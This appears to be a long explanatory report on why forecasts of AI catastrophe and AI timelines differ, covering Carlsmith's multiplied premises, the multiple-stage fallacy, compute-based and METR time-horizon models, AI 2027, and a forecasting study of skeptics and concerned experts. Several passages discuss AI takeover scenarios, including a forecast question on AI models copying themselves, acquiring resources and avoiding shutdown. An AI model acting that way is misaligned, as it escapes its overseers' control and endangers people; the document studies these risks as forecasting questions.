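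The superforecasters' 1% may also have another source, since a forecaster's overall answer need not equal the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. Good Judgment knew of the objection that long chains push estimates down, so it asked them whether multiplying gave a different answer from judging the whole directly. Their median overall answer was five times the product of the medians. That could have happened because many of them trusted their direct impression more, but the example above shows that it could also have happened if none of them did.

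A separate pair of questions produced a higher number. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance to AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is consistent with the 1% because the two figures concern different events. The 2.4% covers an extra 130 years in which a catastrophe could happen. It also doesn't require every one of Carlsmith's premises, so a disaster could count even if there had been no strong incentives to build the system. But the superforecasters evidently thought AGI was harder to build than an APS system, since they gave 80% to APS systems by 2070. A catastrophe from an APS system that falls short of AGI could therefore count towards the 1% but not the 2.4%.

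Carlsmith became only somewhat less confident in his own view after the study. He hadn't found the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and he wasn't sure how much their record on shorter-term questions should count for this one. He also regarded the last premise, to which they gave 40% and he gave 95%, as largely a matter of ethics. But a gap remains without that premise, because the superforecasters' medians for the first five multiply to 0.5%, while his estimates multiply to 5.4%.

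### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, thinks that people who estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps tend to get answers that are far too low. He calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his explanation at length and disputes part of it. Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who argued that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination for president, which Trump went on to win.

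Yudkowsky describes three errors in step-by-step estimates. People forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, or don't adjust it enough. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

A hypothetical example shows how the first error works. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI. In a careful world, there is a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure and, if that happens, a 10% chance that humanity later loses power. In a careless world, both probabilities are 90%. Someone who treats the two worlds as equally likely throughout gives each step 50% and arrives at 25%. But a trillion-dollar failure would raise the probability that the world is careless from 50% to 90%. The second step should therefore get 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 =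 82%, which makes the total 41%.

Soares suspects that Carlsmith made this kind of mistake. He argues that if the first one or two stages that someone named in advance happen, some underlying force is probably making the later stages likely too. He also points out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain by giving each of n steps about 50% will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them.

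Carlsmith had anticipated some of this and, in an appendix, shortened the argument to three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, since he was used to thinking in six premises and deliberately tried to keep his answers consistent. Soares provides a slightly better test. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and then chose numbers for the six-premise version off the cuff, which came to 69%. He had guessed that the longer version would come out lower, so this test wasn't blind either, but the difference was far too small to explain his disagreement with Carlsmith.

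The three-premise version makes the disagreement easier to see. Soares's probability is 1.3 times Carlsmith's on the timing of APS systems, 2.7 times on the difficulty of making them safe, and nearly 5 times on whether unsafe systems would then cause a catastrophe. A reluctance to give extreme probabilities could lead someone who ought to say 95% to say 80%, but it is hard to see how it could lead him to say 20%. Soares attributes much of the gap to beliefs about the world. He expects civilization to squander its warnings, as he thinks it did with the coronavirus, and he doubts there will be many, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone.

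Carlsmith responds to the charge of fallacy by arguing that some claims do require several things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, they would be foolish not to multiply the probabilities. He therefore thinks an estimate should use the steps that the argument actually has, and if some of them share a cause, that cause should be a premise. He considers three steps close to the minimum here, since powerful AI has to arrive, it has to be difficult to control, and people have to fail to control it. He accepted part of the criticism and said he had been thinking about revising the fifth premise to reflect a closer link between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of all human power. He also notes that the flaws in multiplying don't make a direct guess any better, because someone who guesses the overall probability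 may not notice how many things have to happen.

Yudkowsky singled out Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other route likely enough to matter. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine having really watched the earlier steps come true. His first version also listed so many kinds of "other" problem that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He still thinks estimating in steps works well in general, as when businesses predict how many people will complete each stage of a process such as a purchase. But those businesses can usually count how many people got through each stage last month, and nobody can do that for Carlsmith's premises. Experiments on splitting questions into parts, discussed later,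 give a better idea of when this helps.

### Listing the steps to safety

Lifland objects that Carlsmith's chain starts from what has to happen for disaster to occur, whereas he would often start from what has to happen for humanity to be safe. He compares this to a strategy board game, in which good players aim for positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, such a position would have to make it very unlikely that anyone will later deploy a system that takes over. Someone who works through Carlsmith's premises may picture one dangerous system and ask whether people could stop it. But if many companies and governments can build one, stopping the first is not enough, so high probabilities may be justified for premises where they would otherwise seem overconfident.

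Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a good future depends on many things outside his subject, such as whether people misuse AI that works as intended. He agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that takes over, and that he could have stressed this more. Lifland granted that a report on AI doesn't need to cover every other risk, but still thought it was important to work out which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

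Putting "not" in front of every premise doesn't change the result. Carlsmith did this in his appendix, where he gave a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070, a 65% chance that, if they are, safe ones won't be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and an 80% chance that, if safe ones are much harder to build, there still won't be a catastrophe. Any one of these outcomes is enough to avoid catastrophe by this route, so the chance of avoiding it is 1 − 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or about 95%, which is the original calculation subtracted from one. Soares points out that this keeps the original bias toward safety, since a person who gives 50% to each of three such claims will conclude that humanity is 87.5% safe.

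Soares offers a chain of conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive to 2070. Humanity must have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of making AI safe must be fairly easy, and AI researchers must take that problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5% and leave a 77.5% chance of disaster. Soares stresses that these aren't his own estimates. He uses them to show that the same cautious habit can produce a low or a high probability of disaster, depending on which outcome a person chooses to break into steps.

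Carlsmith objected that humanity doesn't need all three. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for example, and researchers who weren't especially competent might still solve an easy problem. Writing s for the chance of survival if at least one of the three conditions fails, the full calculation is

P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775 × s.

Multiplying only the three steps amounts to setting s to zero. Carlsmith's chain has a similar gap, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false. He suggested adding a percentage point or two to allow for this, which implies that the chance of catastrophe when a premise is false is only about 1% or 2%.

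Once s is included, a person can accept all three illustrative numbers and still agree with either side. Given those numbers, Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe implies that s is about 94%, while Soares's 77% implies that it is about 1%.

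## Why do explicit models of AI timelines still give different dates?

Carlsmith's reviewers had to judge each of their probabilities directly. A model of when advanced AI will arrive can instead take some of its inputs from measurements, such as the price of computing or the length of task that AI systems can complete, and software calculates the date. These models can still give different dates because the modellers have to guess the other inputs, and their guesses can move the date by years.

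### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Karnofsky's estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055 came from his reading of it. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train such an AI, which depends on three things:

- **The computation required.** Nobody can measure this for a system that doesn't exist, so Cotra used quantities from biology as anchors. The lowest was the computation that a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave each anchor a weight, with most of it on estimates in between, for training a neural network comparable to a brain.
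- **The falling cost.** Chips get cheaper, and better algorithms get the same result from less computation.
- **The rising spending.** Companies become willing to pay more for a single training run.

The AI becomes affordable in the first year when the money buys enough computation. Suppose, for illustration, that spending doubles every two years, the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years. Together these rates amount to 1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 = 1.3 doublings a year. Multiplying the requirement by ten adds 3.3 doublings, or about two and a half years. The lowest and highest anchors differ by seventeen factors of ten, so moving from one to the other changes the date by more than forty years, even if everyone agrees about prices, algorithms and budgets.

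*AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives the report's median as 2050. It also describes older forecasts that compared computers' operations per second with the brain's. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, arrived at the late 2020s.

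Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's approach in 2021, arguing that the amount of computation in a brain is very weak evidence of how much an AI will need, because the two may use it in completely different ways. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. If he is right, the computation AI needs could be far from all of Cotra's anchors, and good data on prices and spending wouldn't help.

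Later assessments have mostly concerned those other inputs. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept Cotra's method of estimating the requirement and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. It gave 2040 with Davidson's original settings. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that computing and algorithms have since improved faster than the modellers expected, and that updating the model with the new data moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. They think forecasts anchored to the brain have held up surprisingly well, though their own model also relies on growth in training computation. These updates don't settle Yudkowsky's objection, because faster growth means any given requirement will be met sooner but doesn't show which requirement is correct.

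### From the brain to the time horizon

Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, instead estimates the requirement from AI systems' performance, using METR's time horizon. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success on a task to the time people needed for it. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which it gives an 80% chance.

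Kokotajlo considers METR's time horizon measurements the best single source of evidence, but he is nervous about relying on them so much. He believes the people METR timed on the longer tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the shorter ones. Because of how METR fits its curve, a system can also get a lower time horizon by improving on some tasks.

The model that the project published in December 2025 turns this trend into a date for the "automated coder", an AI able to take over all of a leading company's coding. It does so in roughly four steps:

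1. Relate the time horizon to "effective compute", meaning the computation used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms.
2. Choose the time horizon that an automated coder would need, and find the effective compute at which the trend reaches it.
3. Project how fast effective compute will grow, given the supply of chips, the number of researchers, and how much AI speeds up their work.
4. Run many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, to get a spread of dates.

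The model's later stages cover how soon AI matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, which the project calls research taste, and how fast AI then improves itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that data support only some of the parameters and call the others "intuitive guesses".

The structure of the model also involves judgment, as the project found when it replaced its earlier model. The earlier model accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its main milestone was a "superhuman coder", which is somewhat harder to reach than the automated coder. With Lifland's median settings, a simple version of the earlier model put this milestone in January 2027, and the new model puts it in December 2031.

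The forecast moved by five years mainly because the forecasters changed how they modeled AI research. About two of those years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and part of it contained a bug. Slower projected growth in computing and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computation that experiments use. The last year came from updated parameter estimates. Of the five years, only about 0.6 was due to the 80% time horizon growing more slowly than the old settings had implied.

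Some of the apparent change in timelines comes from comparing two different statistics, the most likely year and the median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they accepted a less likely scenario in exchange for more detail. By publication, 2027 was closer to the single most likely year than to anyone's median. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complain that several newspapers then compared the old most likely year with the new median. The two can be far apart when a forecast has a long tail. In December 2025, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

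### The choice of curve

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the *AI 2027* model's code and objected most strongly to the shape of its curve. In the simpler of its two methods, the 80% time horizon started at 15 minutes in 2025 and initially doubled in four and a half months. The forecasters gave about 40% of the weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long (before any speedup from AI doing research). They gave another 40% or so to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the time needed for all future doublings is

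4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, regardless of its starting value or the length the task requires. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

The superexponential curve also reduces the effect of a disagreement about the required task length. Lifland had set it at ten years of human work, and his co-forecaster Nikola at a month and a half. At 2,000 working hours a year, these are about 16 and 10 doublings from 15 minutes. With exponential growth, Lifland's choice puts the milestone about 28 months later than Nikola's. With superexponential growth, the gap is 8 months, because the later doublings take little time.

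We can't yet tell from the data which curve is right. Titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's eleven measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and both fit about equally well. On one curve, task length became infinite by 2030, while on the other it had reached only a few months of work by then.

Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer a superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, since they expect AI systems to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. But METR's time horizon depends on how often an AI succeeds, not on whether a human would do better. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI could outperform everyone at every task and still have a finite time horizon. The *AI 2027* forecasters had acknowledged this problem themselves. Even if the time horizon eventually becomes infinite, superexponential growth may not have begun yet.

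When Kokotajlo switched his December 2025 settings to pure exponential growth, the forecast date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed that the faster recent doubling time of about four months would last, the date was 2030. He thought the recent speed might come from companies rapidly expanding a kind of training called reinforcement learning, and that they couldn't keep doing this at the same pace.

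### How long a task is long enough?

The required task length matters even if everyone accepts exponential growth. Suppose the time horizon is now 16 hours. One forecaster thinks an automated coder needs a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and another thinks it needs 6,000 hours. The first requirement is 125 times the present value, or about 7 doublings, since 2⁷ = 128. The second is 375 times, or about 8.5 doublings.

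| Required time horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 4 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 7 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 6,000 hours | 8.5 | 34 months | 60 months |

A doubling time of four months is close to the recent trend, and seven months is METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. The wait is a little over two years for someone who expects the recent trend to last and chooses the lower requirement, but five years for someone who expects a return to the older trend and chooses the higher one.

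The starting point is also uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't easily check whether the trend continues through the range that matters. Longer tasks cost more to build and to time people on, and Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would have largely given up by 2027. The 16-hour figure is also a 50% time horizon, while the project states its requirements as 80% horizons. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, every row of the table needs two more doublings, which adds 8 to 14 months.

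No experiment has shown what time horizon an automated coder needs. In December 2025, Kokotajlo asked, "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?" The second horizon is 1,200 times the first, so if horizons double every four months, AI would reach it about three and a half years later.

### What moved Kokotajlo's date in April 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasters had switched to a new version of METR's measurements and added results for three new models. Both had estimated that the time horizon was doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo lowered this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his required 80% time horizon from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

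The update doesn't give the number of months each change contributed, but a rough estimate is possible. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at the new doubling time or nearly nine at the old one. The lower requirement would then account for between a third and a half of the roughly 18-month shift, and the new measurements and what he concluded from them would account for the rest. The lower requirement probably accounts for less of the shift in his own model, because the last doublings before the milestone take less time on a superexponential curve.

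Lifland's forecast supports the view that the new data mattered a lot. The update mentions no change in his requirement, yet his median moved by at least as much as Kokotajlo's. The comparison isn't exact, because a shorter doubling time cuts more months from a later forecast. Data and judgment are also hard to separate here. Opus 4.6 was new evidence, but Kokotajlo had to use judgment to conclude from an impressive model that a one-year task was enough, when he had previously wanted a three-year task.

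### Replacing one guess with another

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways of estimating the effective compute that an automated coder needs, because the required time horizon was so uncertain. One uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The other uses the revenue of the leading AI developer.

A simple version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers then worked twice as fast with AI, an uplift of 2. He took the excess over 1 to be doubling every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of about May 2028.

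This method is less sensitive to the requirement. In the project's full model, an automated coder has an uplift of 32, and using that number would add less than four months. The other two inputs matter more. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound for present uplift was 1.04, from a METR study that METR thinks understated the effect. Using that lower bound and keeping everything else the same gives a wait of 44 months and a date in 2030.

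The surveys are weak evidence that uplift is rising. The initial figure of 1.25 is the median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the figure of 4 from seven months later is a geometric mean from a different survey. Employees may also overestimate how much their own product helps them, though this would distort the growth rate only if the bias changed over time.

The revenue method has a well-measured starting point, but the forecasters still have to decide how much an AI company would be earning when it first has an automated coder. Because they expected a slowdown, they also set current growth at five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold. Each forecaster then decided how much weight to give uplift, revenue and the time horizon, with the most going to uplift.

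The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident, but Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own values for it. The medians moved only slightly in August, and a commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for AI that matches top experts had not come closer together. Lifland replied that the absolute gap had stayed about the same and that this was somewhat concerning.

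The August update also resolved a difference in what the forecasters were predicting. The project's supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for delays such as government intervention, but some forecasters had been assuming no such delays. The forecasters decided that they would all assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

### Should people publish guesses as models?

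In an exchange with critics of *AI 2027*, Lifland argued that accounting for every important factor requires estimating several of them by intuition. He thought it was better to make these estimates public, because a model with visible guesses gives readers more to examine than a vague explanation does. He also pointed out that people often find forecasts useful even when they include intuitive estimates, as in intelligence analysis.

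One critic accepted that such models are worth publishing but wanted the assumptions that determine the answer to be prominent, along with tests of what happens when they change. Another objected to the models' precision, arguing that someone who can't say why a median should be 40 rather than 50 should use both and report the resulting range of dates. Lifland agreed that nobody can estimate the parameters precisely, but he valued the work mostly as a new framework for thinking about the question.

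dynomight, in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, asks how much the mathematics really contributes. He describes the classic way to forecast as "Think hard" and then "Make up some numbers", and suspects that a model may not improve on it much. His alternative is to draw plausible continuations of a graph by hand. If someone draws twenty curves through METR's data and five of them reach the required time horizon before 2030, that person's probability is 25%.

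Drawing has an advantage when the choice of curve largely determines the answer. A forecaster who has to draw a line going straight up in 2029 will notice what they are assuming, whereas a 10% reduction in doubling time sounds modest. A drawing can also show shapes that have no convenient formula, such as a plateau followed by another rise. But someone still has to choose the required time horizon, and a drawing doesn't show whether its author expects more chips, better algorithms or faster research.

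An explicit model lets other people check whether its assumptions fit together. Titotal ran the *AI 2027* model backward and found that it implied AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Nikola's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They still defended the main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, although Lifland later thought the corrections might move their median significantly.

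Models can also help identify where forecasters disagree. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still give different dates, because one of them thinks benchmarks show less about progress toward human-level AI. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. In the project's model, much of that dispute would appear as a difference in the required time horizon, and better forecasts of benchmark scores would not resolve it.

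Simplifying the model doesn't remove the disagreement. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's December model. The METR model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, assuming that computing and algorithms keep improving at current rates. Kokotajlo's median for full automation is the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Titotal thinks extra parameters often make a model worse when there is little data to fit them to. Lifland prefers to make his best guess about each factor, because leaving one out amounts to assuming it has no effect.

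A model can be consistent and still be wrong. The three methods that gave similar dates in August all rely on guessed inputs, so their agreement can't show that the guesses are right.

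## Does the disagreement survive long and careful argument?

Kokotajlo and Lifland work from the same model, and their dates for automated coding are only about two years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice gathered people who disagreed far more than that and had them argue for months. If haste caused their disagreement, the extra time should have narrowed it.

### The persuasion tournament

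The institute's first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters estimated various risks to humanity between June and October 2022. Some were experts on a particular risk, such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams, with incentives to share persuasive arguments.

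*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much. The experts also gave higher estimates for other dangers, but the difference was much larger for AI. Yet the two groups often agreed about near-term AI developments, and a later section compares their accuracy.

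Some readers thought the participants hadn't argued enough. Alexander suspected that many of them had never really encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction, and that they couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Others complained that team discussions had dwindled, or that too few participants knew much about machine learning.

### Two months on a single question

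Rosenberg's team designed a smaller study partly to test these criticisms. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The study ran in April and May 2023. The institute published its report in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The team chose 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, from tournament participants who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the risk above 10%. Everyone estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million,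 or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The skeptics first read Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century, along with other material on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. They also argued on an online forum, and most of the skeptics attended sessions where they could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

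Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups' forecasts didn't overlap at the start or at the end. The highest final forecast among the skeptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

Even the concerned group's five-point drop had little to do with the skeptics. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs, not counting one who only corrected a typo. But the skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it's hard to say that the group moved in either direction.

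Both groups seem to have understood most of what they were rejecting. At the end, the team asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments mostly matched the opponents' own. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. This argument is close to the point that Soares and Lifland made against Carlsmith's chain, and it is the most direct answer to the skeptics' own leading argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

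### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The participants and the team came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The team turned 33 of them into questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They spent about an hour on each of four other questions, some of which were fuller versions of questions among the 33. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers, the team worked out how likely each person must think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

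The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR reported these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly move, widening the gap to about 30.3 points. If METR didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

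To find the expected gap, the team needed one probability for METR's finding. Blake had given it 15% and Yael 31.5%, which the team combined into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.2 points. The small difference apparently arises because their score measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

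It may seem odd that two months of searching produced nothing better, but consistent probabilities make large expected shifts rare. Yael can't expect to change her mind on average. If she weights her two conditional estimates by her own 31.5%, she gets back the 22.9% she started with. Her expected forecast falls only because the combined probability is lower than hers, and it falls by

(0.315 − 0.222) × (30.5 − 19.4) = 1.0 point.

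A question can therefore close a large gap only if the two people disagree a lot about how likely an event is, and learning whether it happens would greatly change at least one person's view of the risk. In the team's invented example, Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning whether it happens would remove almost all of their disagreement. The real participants didn't find a question like that.

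The skeptics' low starting point also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%. The median skeptic would have gone to 1% if METR reported the dangerous abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that. Most of the expected convergence comes from the case where 2030 passes without such a report and the concerned group worries a little less.

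Some questions would push the groups further apart. One was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that their probability of catastrophe had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts, and one explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mainly take such a change as a sign that new information had come to light. Still, the result suggests that each forecast rested partly on trust in other people's judgment rather than on steps the forecaster had worked out.

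### Ten minutes or an hour

Two of the cruxes offer a small test of whether haste explains the disagreement, because participants answered a ten-minute version and later an hour-long version of much the same question. The second crux asked whether AI would kill large numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the later event. The table gives each group's medians.

| | Concerned, ten minutes | Concerned, an hour | Skeptics, ten minutes | Skeptics, an hour |
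|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR reports dangerous abilities | 40% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe if so | 20% | 25% | 0.25% | 1% |
| Two deadly AI events | 9% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Existential catastrophe if so | 37% | 17% | 0.32% | 1.3% |

The conditional forecasts changed a great deal. The concerned group's estimate of the chance of catastrophe after two deadly events was 116 times the skeptics' in the ten-minute version and 13 times the skeptics' in the longer one. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group thought catastrophe was more likely if the events happened than if they didn't, in which case it put the chance at 23%. In the longer version, it thought catastrophe was less likely if they happened.

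The wording changed somewhat between versions and people had discussed the questions in the meantime, so the extra minutes may not be the only reason the answers changed. But the answers suggest that quick estimates of individual steps can be unstable even among people who know the subject. The overall forecasts barely changed, perhaps because neither group thought these events were likely enough to affect them much.

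### Agreement about AI, disagreement about its effects

At a participant's suggestion, the team also asked about longer periods and a wider range of outcomes. In the table, "powerful AI" means AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The bad outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
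|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI by 2100, but not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one bad outcome from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| At least one bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

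The groups agreed about the arrival of powerful AI but gave dates 405 years apart for AI displacing humans. The skeptics resemble the invented person in the first section who accepted every step of an argument except the one from capable AI to a transformed society. They expected a delay partly because a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought AI would need robots to gain power over physical resources, and that robots would take longer. Finally, they thought people might decide not to deploy powerful AI, or find it too expensive.

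These are causal claims, and a person could assign each one a probability, so the skeptics weren't relying only on an impression that nothing much ever happens.

The near-agreement over a thousand years is less reliable than the medians suggest. Three-quarters of the concerned group gave a lower chance of avoiding every bad outcome than the skeptics' 70%. Also, probably no one has a detailed model of AI in the year 2700, so some of these numbers may be little more than impressions.

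Agreement about economic growth wouldn't settle the question of risk either. Ten participants thought growth above 15% would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The concerned group was split six to five, with the majority saying less likely. Some participants reasoned that AI must be under control if the economy was growing that fast, while others saw the growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

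### How much this tells against haste

The median skeptic here spent two working weeks on one subject, unlike most respondents to the AI Impacts survey. Differences that remain after that much work can't come simply from people answering before they have thought. The skeptics also spent more than twice as many hours as their opponents, whose forecasts were more than 100 times as high.

But Rosenberg's team picked people whose disagreement was likely to last. The skeptics had already kept their estimates below 1% through a tournament designed to change people's minds, and many of the concerned participants worked on AI safety. Anyone who would change their mind after a week of reading was unlikely to be in either group. The study is therefore good evidence that some disagreement survives long argument, but poor evidence about how much of the disagreement among thousands of ordinary AI researchers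 would survive it.

People can also spend 80 hours defending a first impression. Rosenberg and colleagues say that motivated reasoning, or a worldview that people find hard to put into words, may have shaped the forecasts more than explicit argument did. If so, the forecasts would be overall judgments that began as snap judgments and were later thought through. A better test would have recorded each participant's estimate before they had read anything about AI risk, but that was impossible with people who had forecast it professionally or worked on it for years.

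Failure to converge isn't unusual in this format. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas most of the forecasters' questions would not resolve until 2030.

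### Who trusts an argument with many steps?

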